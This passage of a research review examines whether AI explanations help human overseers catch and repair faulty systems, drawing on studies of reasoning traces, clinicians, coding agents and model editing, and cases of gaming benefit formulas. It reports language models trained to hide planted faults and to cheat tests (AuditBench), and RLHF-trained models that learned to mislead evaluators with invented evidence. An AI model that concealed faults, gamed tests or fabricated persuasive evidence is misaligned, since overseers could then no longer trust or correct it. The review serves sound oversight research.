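Readers' sense that they understand a reasoning trace is a poor guide to whether they do. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones. They took traces that two open models had written for simple arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite the next part. If the meaning of a later sentence changed, they counted the deleted sentence as having influenced it. Eighty people with university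 degrees then answered 50 questions about which of four sentences had influenced a marked one.

Readers chose the correct sentence 29 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 per cent. Nobody scored above 48 per cent. People who took longer over a question did no better, and neither did those with a scientific background or experience of AI. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the readers chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct only 40 per cent of the time.

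One question shows why the task is so hard. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the marked sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters." That sentence depends on an earlier one, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model writes something else. A reader might well pick the sentence that restates the problem, because it contains the figure, but deleting that sentence makes no difference because the model still has the figure in the problem itself.

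In this example, deleting the sentence changed what the model wrote next, but that doesn't necessarily change its final answer, and both models solved all of these problems. The experiment is good evidence that people can't tell how a trace came about by reading it, but they might still be able to use the trace to check the arithmetic. That would be enough for an overseer who only needs to know whether the answer is right.

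The result also varied a lot between the models. People scored 38 per cent on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 21 per cent, below chance, on traces from Qwen3. An overseer's experience with one model may therefore mislead them about another.

### Making an answer cheaper to check

The hopeful view is that explanations reduce overreliance by making errors easier to find. Helena Vasconcelos and co-authors argued in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance, despite considerable earlier evidence that they increase it.

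An example with invented numbers shows how both could happen. Suppose an overseer believes that 10 per cent of outputs are wrong, that accepting a wrong one costs $100, and that a check always finds the error. He should then check whenever a check costs less than $10. An explanation that shows him where to look might cut the cost of a check from $12 to $4, making it worthwhile. But if the explanation also convinces him that only 3 per cent of outputs are wrong, he will think a check is worth no more than $3 and will accept the output without checking.

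Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found signs of both effects. They gave 308 people factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a language model's answer, and some answers included a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, or both.

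| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions on which intuition misleads, so people who saw neither explanations nor sources accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Explanations alone made people accept both kinds of answer more often. Sources alone made them accept right answers more often and wrong ones less often, which is what an overseer needs. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

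Sources probably have an effect partly because they make answers easier to check. Forty-five people wrote that they had departed from the model's answer when the sources contradicted it. But 189 of the 308 people never opened a source, and some said that just seeing links made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, but a system that supplied irrelevant or invented sources could gain the same credibility.

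Some explanations also contained contradictions that made the errors easy to find. The explanation for the wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as around 213 million and South America's as around 430 million. Dividing one by the other gives a share of about half, which is enough to refute the answer. People accepted wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent. This comparison rests on only three self-contradictory explanations, and Kim and colleagues had not planted the contradictions, so other features of those three questions may have played a part.

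An explanation can make an AI system's output easier to check only if people read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, set out to study trust and found that many participants barely read the explanations. Participants predicted which university students would drop out. They made a first choice, saw an AI system's suggestion, usually with an explanation of which facts about the student had counted most, and then made a final choice. In one task, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick a particular option, which 87 per cent of those tested missed. Across the study, people spent less than five seconds on 45 per cent of the explanations.

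Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well. It appeared in the easiest task, where the AI system agreed with everyone's first choice. People generally spent about 46 per cent less time on their final choice when the system agreed with them. That is reasonable if they are looking for a reason to change their minds, but it also makes them least likely to notice a bad explanation when they and the system have made the same mistake.

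Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent on the first choice to 72.3 per cent on the final one. The system's suggestions were right about 73 per cent of the time, so participants would have done as well by always following them. The improvement is therefore not evidence that they could tell good suggestions from bad ones.

### Convincing reasons for false claims

Explanations are most dangerous when they are well argued but support a false claim. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 people to rate how likely 20 news headlines were to be true. After each rating, an AI system called the headline true or false, and it was wrong about half the time. For about half of the participants, the system also gave a reason. Participants could then revise their rating.

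Wrong AI verdicts given with explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones by more than the same verdicts did alone. They also changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did. Neither a high score on a test of reflective thinking nor distrust of AI reliably protected people. Logical flaws did help people resist, since they found an explanation less credible when its claims, even if true, did not support the verdict.

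The comparison with honest explanations needs care because someone who already doubts a false headline can't doubt it much more, so an honest explanation may have had less room to change their rating. The researchers also selected the explanations for quality, so the results show the effect of good arguments for false claims, not the harm done by typical mistaken explanations. Other studies have found that text written by language models to persuade people can shift their attitudes.

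A longer preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also covered trivia, with 1,192 participants in all. In one example, it treats the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange, so people persuaded by the "deceptive" explanation had learned something true. The news results are therefore safer to rely on.

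### Clinicians with a model's diagnosis

Most people in these experiments knew little about the subject, but clinicians might be expected to notice when an explanation makes no medical sense. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in December 2023. According to Physician's Weekly, 457 clinicians read cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. They assessed two cases unaided, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a systematically biased model's predictions. The Hospitalist reported that 226 of the clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 did not.

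Patient Safety Learning's summary of the trial, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), reports that the biased model's predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and that explanations did not mitigate the harm. When clinicians saw the standard model's predictions with explanations, their accuracy was 4.4 points higher than when they worked unaided. That gain combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation, so it can't show that the explanation helped.

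A study of 35 neurosurgeons measured the effect of an AI system's predictions separately from the effect of explaining them. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that the surgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone and 87.7 per cent of the time with the system's predictions. Adding a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction raised their accuracy to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

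A newer trial had more favourable results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis.

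Part of the 7.2 points may come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 per cent when it did not. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for the reasoning after adjusting statistically for this difference. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where all formats were equally right or equally wrong, but they point out that this also removed cases where the advice could have made the most difference.

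Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63 to 80 per cent of cases with the list and in 30 per cent with step-by-step reasoning. They followed a similar share of wrong diagnoses, 25 to 31 per cent, when GPT-4 gave no reasoning.

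The reasoning made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses, as traces did in Palod and colleagues' experiment. Errors in the reasoning made little difference. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses 91 per cent of the time when the reasoning was correct and 94 per cent of the time when it contained errors.

GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists in the trial. When a system outperforms the people using it, anything that leads them to accept more of its diagnoses tends to raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes. Patients still benefit, but an overseer whose job is to catch those mistakes has not become more useful.

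### Checking an agent's work

An overseer of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by itself, can often run the agent's work and see what happens rather than rely only on an explanation. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people use this opportunity. They asked 36 people with some knowledge of Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before handing it over. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functions.

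Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In 79 per cent of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced where the checking had gone wrong:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
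| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without going through these stages.)

Most failures came from checks that could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. One participant said of the automatic tests that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". The passing tests seem to have worked much like a reassuring explanation, in that the results were true but people took them to cover more than they did.

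A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

The researchers did not vary the agent's explanations, so the study can't show whether better ones would have helped. It does suggest that a useful explanation would list the requirements the tests had not covered, since that would have directed people to the refund problem. A description of the agent's diligence would have given them another reason to stop looking.

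### Language models as readers of explanations

Organisations increasingly have one language model check another's work, and explanations can affect these models differently from human overseers. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on restaurant recommendations, a detailed account of the checks supposedly made led models to reject many more correct recommendations. Their signal-detection sensitivity barely changed, from 2.42 to 2.66, but their lean fell from −0.94 to −1.59. This means the account made them stricter, whereas explanations had made the people in Palod's and Kim's experiments more lenient.

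The difference may come from the task more than from the reader. Chen and colleagues told the models that the assistant was sometimes wrong, told them to verify its claims, and gave them the evidence against every wrong recommendation. Each extra claim in the account was then one more that a model might fail to confirm. No people judged the same recommendations, so nobody knows whether people would have become stricter too.

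The models' stated reasons support this interpretation. The basic version of the task showed customer reviews without naming the restaurant they described, and the models cited this as the problem in about 60 per cent of the wrongful rejections. Adding the names eliminated that complaint and cut the odds of a wrongful rejection by about two-thirds. But the three models that had reacted to detailed accounts still rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts grew longer. With the names included, one of them, Qwen3-Next, rejected 25 per cent of correct recommendations when it saw no account and 65 per cent when it saw the fullest one.

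Whenever the recommendation was wrong, the fullest account included a false claim that the assistant had specifically re-examined the requirement the restaurant failed. The models still caught essentially every error, so this claim did not outweigh the evidence they could see.

A stricter model gives human overseers more rejections to review. If 10 per cent of outputs are wrong and the rates from the experiment's basic version hold, the model would send an overseer about 45 of every 100 outputs without an explanation, including 35 correct ones. With a detailed explanation, it would send about 64, including 54 correct ones. After many false alarms, the overseer might start approving the rejected outputs without much thought.

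A model's reported confidence may not help an overseer decide which rejections to examine. On a scale of 0 to 100, Qwen3-Next's reported confidence averaged 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Claude Opus 4.6's was a better indication of error, averaging 66.1 for wrong rejections and 79.8 for right acceptances.

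## Experiments on the changes overseers make to AI systems

When an overseer approves a faulty AI system or repairs it in the wrong place, the mistake affects every case the system handles afterwards, whereas accepting one wrong diagnosis harms one patient. Few studies follow an overseer from reading an explanation to changing a system to seeing the result. Most cover only one of these steps, and several of those involve no human participants.

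### Approving a system

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether the choice of explanation could lead people to approve a model they would otherwise refuse. They asked 47 law students, all with at least some knowledge of bail decisions, which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race, gender and other facts to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend, but ignored earlier jail terms and failures to appear.

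Next, 41 of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
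| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between one in ten and seven in ten is too large to attribute to chance.

Computer scientists call the agreement in the middle column fidelity, but an explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful. Suppose that everyone in the invented bank's penalised postcodes rents their home and everyone else owns theirs. An explanation that used renting instead of postcode would match every decision but would be wrong about how the bank made them.

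This is the clearest experimental case of an explanation distorting an intervention, because the answers from students who saw the real rules show what an informed overseer would have decided. However, the decision was hypothetical, and the researchers had searched for explanations that left out race and gender, so the result shows what a determined provider could achieve rather than the effect of ordinary explanations. The six remaining students could explore the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one would have deployed it. Six people are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that overseers are harder to mislead when they choose what to ask about a model.

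The closest recent study, though not a direct replication, is *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026). It used a model that predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and that everyone else will pass. The model is right 93.7 per cent of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would be right 94.8 per cent of the time. Each of 83 people judged eight candidates with the model's predictions in front of them. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile, the prediction and the name of the university behind the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates.

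Everything on the screen was true, but none of it showed how the model worked. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail. People who saw all of it agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3 per cent of the time, compared with 75.3 per cent. They also trusted it more than the group with the least information did. In that group, 12 of 28 people raised a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, but nobody in any group worked out the model's rule.

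Correll and colleagues did not ask anyone whether to deploy the model, so their experiment shows how an explanation could lead people to wrongly approve a model, but not whether they would. Unlike in the earlier result, the explanation misled people even though none of its reasons were false or substituted.

### Finding a fault

Overseers have to find a fault they don't already suspect before they can fix it. Researchers initially hoped that attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that counted most towards a prediction, would help them do this. In one well-known demonstration, such an explanation revealed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

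*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) examined whether people could spot a faulty model using maps that highlight the parts of a picture behind its predictions. The researchers trained a model on pictures in which every bird appeared against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The model could sort backgrounds containing no animal with 97 per cent accuracy, and the maps correctly highlighted the backgrounds. In a separate test, 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each model for sale. With three types of map, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound one. Most testers noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended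 the model anyway. The testers rejected a model trained on mislabelled pictures more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

A larger study two years later compared how people handle faults they suspect and faults they don't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and warned only some of them that the models might rely on irrelevant cues. People who weren't warned gave the faulty models a median rating of 3 with each of three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. People who were warned rejected the faulty models, with a median rating of 2, only if they saw scores for how strongly predictions depended on a named concept, such as a tag in the corner of the image.

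People who saw no explanation were the most willing to deploy the faulty models, so the explanations did not cause the failure to intervene. They made people less willing to deploy these models, but not enough. Part of this effect may have been general doubt, because people who had not been warned and saw a list of influential training images also gave a sound model a rating of 3 instead of 4.

The paper's tests on X-rays show a basic limitation of attribution maps. If a model has learned to rely on a hospital's tag, a map can reveal this only on an X-ray that has the tag, and an overseer who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to pick one. The maps also highlighted tags for models that ignored them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way to measure whether explanations contain signs of an unknown cue, and reached more optimistic conclusions about some explanations.

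In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 faults in each of 56 language models and trained the models not to admit the fault. For example, some models subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others wrote code that passed the given tests without solving the problem. An AI agent questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the fault. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

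The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a helper model to write many varied beginnings of texts, had the suspect model continue them, and gave the agent all the results. When the agent had to write the beginnings itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

Tools that explain a model's internal activity did less well. One of these, the sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into features that people can label. On the models that were easiest to audit, five tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

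Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons why good evidence often didn't lead to a good diagnosis:

- The agent neglected the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never used it.
- The tool drew the agent away from better work. When it had summaries of earlier automated tests, it questioned the suspect model about a third as often, and many of its questions followed up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that had nothing to do with the fault.
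- The agent saw the evidence but missed its meaning. For a model that cheats on coding tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

Internal explanations sometimes helped the agent considerably. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. For one of these models, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 when it had features about AI governance to guide its questions. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that only generate varied text.

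The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a person might use the same tools better. The paper cites an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective, though they had only one model to investigate. The scoring was also generous, because an overseer who receives ten guesses still has to find out which, if any, is right. The benchmark therefore shows how an explanation can mislead an investigation, but not how often a person makes the wrong repair as a result.

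One small study does link people's reading of an explanation to a repair of the AI system. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), people look at the visual concepts an image classifier uses and mark the irrelevant ones. The method then removes those concepts and retrains the classifier.

### Editing where the explanation points

Knowing where a fault sits inside a model looks like the obvious guide to repairing it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this idea on stored facts. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running result. A method called causal tracing looks for the layers that carry a particular fact:

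1. Give the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of the right answer, Seattle. In the paper's example it is 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but at one layer (in practice, a few neighbouring layers) copy in the activity from the clean run.
4. Measure how much of the probability returns.

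$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, layer restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

A large effect means that the restored layer carries much of the information. The natural next step is to edit that layer. An editing method called ROME changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as a different city. If *p* is the probability of the new answer before the edit and *p′* the probability after it, the success of the edit is

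$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing is a good guide to where to edit a model. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and edited each fact at several layers. Edits did not generally work better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

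ROME's edits were more than 96 per cent successful on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods, and for erasing or strengthening a fact instead of replacing it. In all these cases, tracing explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variation in success.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the place that stores it. Suppose layers 16 to 20 supply "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 can still add a signal for another city to the running result that is strong enough to carry through to the answer. In their view, tracing may correctly locate the information, but an editor needs to know where a change will have the most effect.

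An overseer also can't safely infer the reverse, that an explanation was right because editing the component it identified changed the model's behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) showed how weak this evidence can be. Wang and Veitch started from an earlier method for making a model more truthful by editing its attention heads, the components that move information between words. Their model had 1,024 heads. The method trains a simple classifier on each head's activity to tell true answers from false ones, picks the 16 heads whose classifiers are most accurate, and pushes their activity in the "true" direction.

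Pushing those 16 heads made the answers more truthful, whereas pushing 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. But the method calculates the push from the same activity it uses to choose the heads, so it may produce worse edits at other heads. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at any given set of heads by training the model to prefer true answers to false ones, while allowing the edit to act only through those heads.

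The best edit at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training all of them, but in many cases the best edit at 16 random heads did too. Of 24 single heads picked at random, 5 gave equally good results, and the classifier had not done well on any of them. If edits work in so many places, success at one of them is almost no evidence of where the model represents truth. The experiment covers one behaviour in one small model, but a single clear counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't by itself confirm an explanation.

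Explaining the model again after an edit may not show whether the edit worked. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, edited facts in a small model and then applied an explanation tool built for the unedited version. A score for how well the tool could replace the model's own computation fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact and hardly changed on prompts about related facts. The tool was therefore least reliable on the prompts an overseer would want to use to check the edit.

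No overseer chose an edit in these three studies. The studies show how an overseer could plausibly misdirect a repair, or become falsely confident in one, but not that anyone has done so.

### When a located edit pays off

Results from October 2026 show that an explanation can sometimes guide a better repair. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied AI agents that ask needless questions. For example, a user asks an agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means, even though only one is addressed to Sam. A rule-based overseer flagged each needless question and supplied the right action. Two human annotators, one of them an author, agreed closely with its verdicts on a sample.

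In each of five small models, the researchers found a direction in the internal activity that separated asking from acting. Shifting the activity along this direction at a single layer turned 72 to 100 per cent of the needless questions into actions. Shifting the activity in random directions had almost no effect.

The researchers also examined why the models asked questions about clear requests. In four of the five models, the internal activity indicated that the request was clear even when the model went on to ask. The researchers altered that signal in two of these four, and the decision whether to ask hardly ever changed. An overseer who made the natural assumption that these models had mistaken clear requests for ambiguous ones would have tried to improve their detection of ambiguity when it already worked.

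The researchers then trained each model on the overseer's corrections in two ways, changing only the layers around the located decision or changing all layers. To pass, a repair had to halve both the overseer's interventions and a wider measure of the overseer's workload, keep nearly all the questions about genuinely ambiguous requests, and leave the model's general abilities intact.

| Model | Runs passed, located layers only | Runs passed, all layers |
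|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The located repair passed 4 of 13 runs and ordinary training passed 9. On Qwen the located repair was clearly better, because ordinary training, which changes all layers, also suppressed legitimate questions. On gemma ordinary training was clearly better, and the located repair produced a model that never asked anything. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down two rules, one after the other, for predicting which method would work better on a new model. Both rules failed, and they did not try a third.

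Even the success on Qwen doesn't prove that the explanation found the right layers, because the experiment compared training those layers with training every layer, not with training an equal number of other layers. Wang and Veitch's result suggests that other layers might have worked too.

The explanation was more useful for deciding when to step in. On Qwen, the researchers did not change the weights. They shifted the model's activity only when it was about to ask a question even though its internal signal marked the request as clear. Failures fell from 86–95 per 200 episodes to 16–24. An instruction in the prompt not to ask unnecessary questions increased the overseer's interventions in all three runs.

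Sometimes the fault is in the software around the model. The researchers had first planned to study agents that repeated a question after the user had answered it, which happened in 45 to 67 per cent of episodes. In both models they checked, the problem disappeared once the software included the agent's earlier question in its input. An overseer who changed the weights without checking the software would have retrained the model to compensate for that missing text.

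This study comes closer than most to testing the full chain, because it measures how much work is left for the overseer after the repair. But the overseer was a program that already knew the right answers, so it could not be misled. Each task also involved only a one-line request and three items.

### Training a model on approval

Overseers can change a model by giving it feedback, without having to locate a fault. Lang and colleagues predicted that training on people's approval would reward whatever looks good to them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers in one task, and wrote programs in the other. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on tests of their own.

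The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which scored outputs using a stand-in for human approval. A reward model scored answers to the questions. It was trained either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. Programs were scored on whether they passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

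| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

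Training hardly made the models more accurate. With general preferences as the reward, evaluators caught about 53 of every 100 wrong answers before training and 30 after. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited evidence that made no sense. After training, they were consistent, and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case the model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing with it. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. For one problem, the trained model's wrong program passed 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's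 full tests but was harder to catch than the untrained model's wrong program, which passed 58.3 per cent.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them for correct output. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The damage therefore came from rewarding apparent quality, not from reinforcement learning itself.

In this experiment, training meant to improve the models left people less able to oversee them. But the training didn't use the evaluators' own verdicts, so the study doesn't follow one overseer through judging a model, changing it and judging it again. It also can't separate the effect of the models' arguments from the effect of the answers they supported. The models were small, and people with more time might have caught more errors.

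Later work has mostly tried to explain the effect. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) treats it as a case of a model abruptly switching to another way of earning reward when the reward is a flawed substitute for the real goal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias in people's preferences can pass through the reward model and make a system more likely to agree with its users. Training directly on reasoning traces carries a similar risk, because a model can learn to write acceptable traces without changing the behaviour that overseers object to.

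Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs from the model's internal activity. The best earlier detector had scored 99.3 per cent, where chance is 50, at separating good outputs from bad ones on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. A similar detector did little better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead as a side effect of ordinary training. An auditing tool that finds planted faults may therefore miss faults that overseers' feedback creates.

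## Evidence from systems in use

Outside experiments, people respond to decision rules when real loans and benefits depend on them, but it is harder to tell whether they are acting on an explanation, the rule itself or only a guess about what counts. The best-documented case of gaming comes from Colombia, where the rule was a simple points formula, not an AI system.

### A benefits formula in the hands of local officials

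In the 1990s, Colombia interviewed poor households and gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. An urban family that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, while municipalities conducted the interviews and entered the answers. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to local administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet.

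Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people. From 1998, far more people scored just below the threshold than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years. Nothing about poverty itself changes at 47, so honest scores should show no such jump. The researchers checked several innocent explanations:

- The formula might simply produce more scores below 47. They counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump.
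- People might have become poorer, especially in the recession of 1999. But when they applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which did not decide anyone's benefits, the scores showed no jump.
- Officials might have moved on to poorer neighbourhoods. The balance of interviews between poorer and richer areas stayed roughly the same.

They then looked for signs of how the cheating worked. Most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so someone had usually changed the answers rather than just overwriting the score. About 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers to others interviewed in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97 per cent fell below the threshold, compared with about half of those in the 1993 survey. Ninety-one per cent were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on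 a single day, all with a score of 31.

This was gaming, since changing a form makes nobody poorer. But it seems to have been mainly the work of officials, whereas strategic classification assumes that affected people change their own features. To see whether politics played a part, Camacho and Conover measured the jump in each municipality as

$$\text{jump} = \frac{\text{share within 3 points below the threshold} - \text{share within 3 points above}}{3}$$

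In the six months before a mayoral election, the jump was larger where the previous election had been close. An increase of one standard deviation in competitiveness went with an increase of 0.18 standard deviations in the jump. The study found no such link in two comparison periods further from the election. The jump was also slightly smaller where more people read the main national newspaper, which suggests that public scrutiny reduced it a little.

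The timing suggests that giving officials the formula was the cause, because an official who knows it can work out which answers will bring a family's score under 47. But there was no comparison group of municipalities that never received it, and people were also learning in those years that they needed a low score. Many had previously believed, wrongly, that an interview was enough, and local politicians had responded by holding more interviews before elections.

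Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, at a cost of about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. They call this a "back of the envelope" calculation. The people with suspiciously similar answers make up only about a seventh of the three million. Some of those who gained may have been poor people the formula had missed.

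The government introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret, but Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulating the second census.

### Hiding a television

Abhijit Banerjee and co-authors reported in 2018 on a field experiment in Indonesia, where the government uses a census of household assets to decide who gets help. In randomly chosen provinces, the census included a question about flat-screen televisions. In a separate survey six months later, households in those provinces reported owning fewer televisions than households elsewhere did. The difference later faded, and television sales did not change.

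People had apparently hidden their televisions instead of going without them, so this too was gaming. They had only guessed from the question that a television might count against them. Participants in the Kenyan phone experiment also changed their behaviour without seeing the formula, but they often guessed wrong. It is easier to guess that owning a television makes a household look richer than to guess what sending more texts implies about income.

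### Borrowers who saw their credit score

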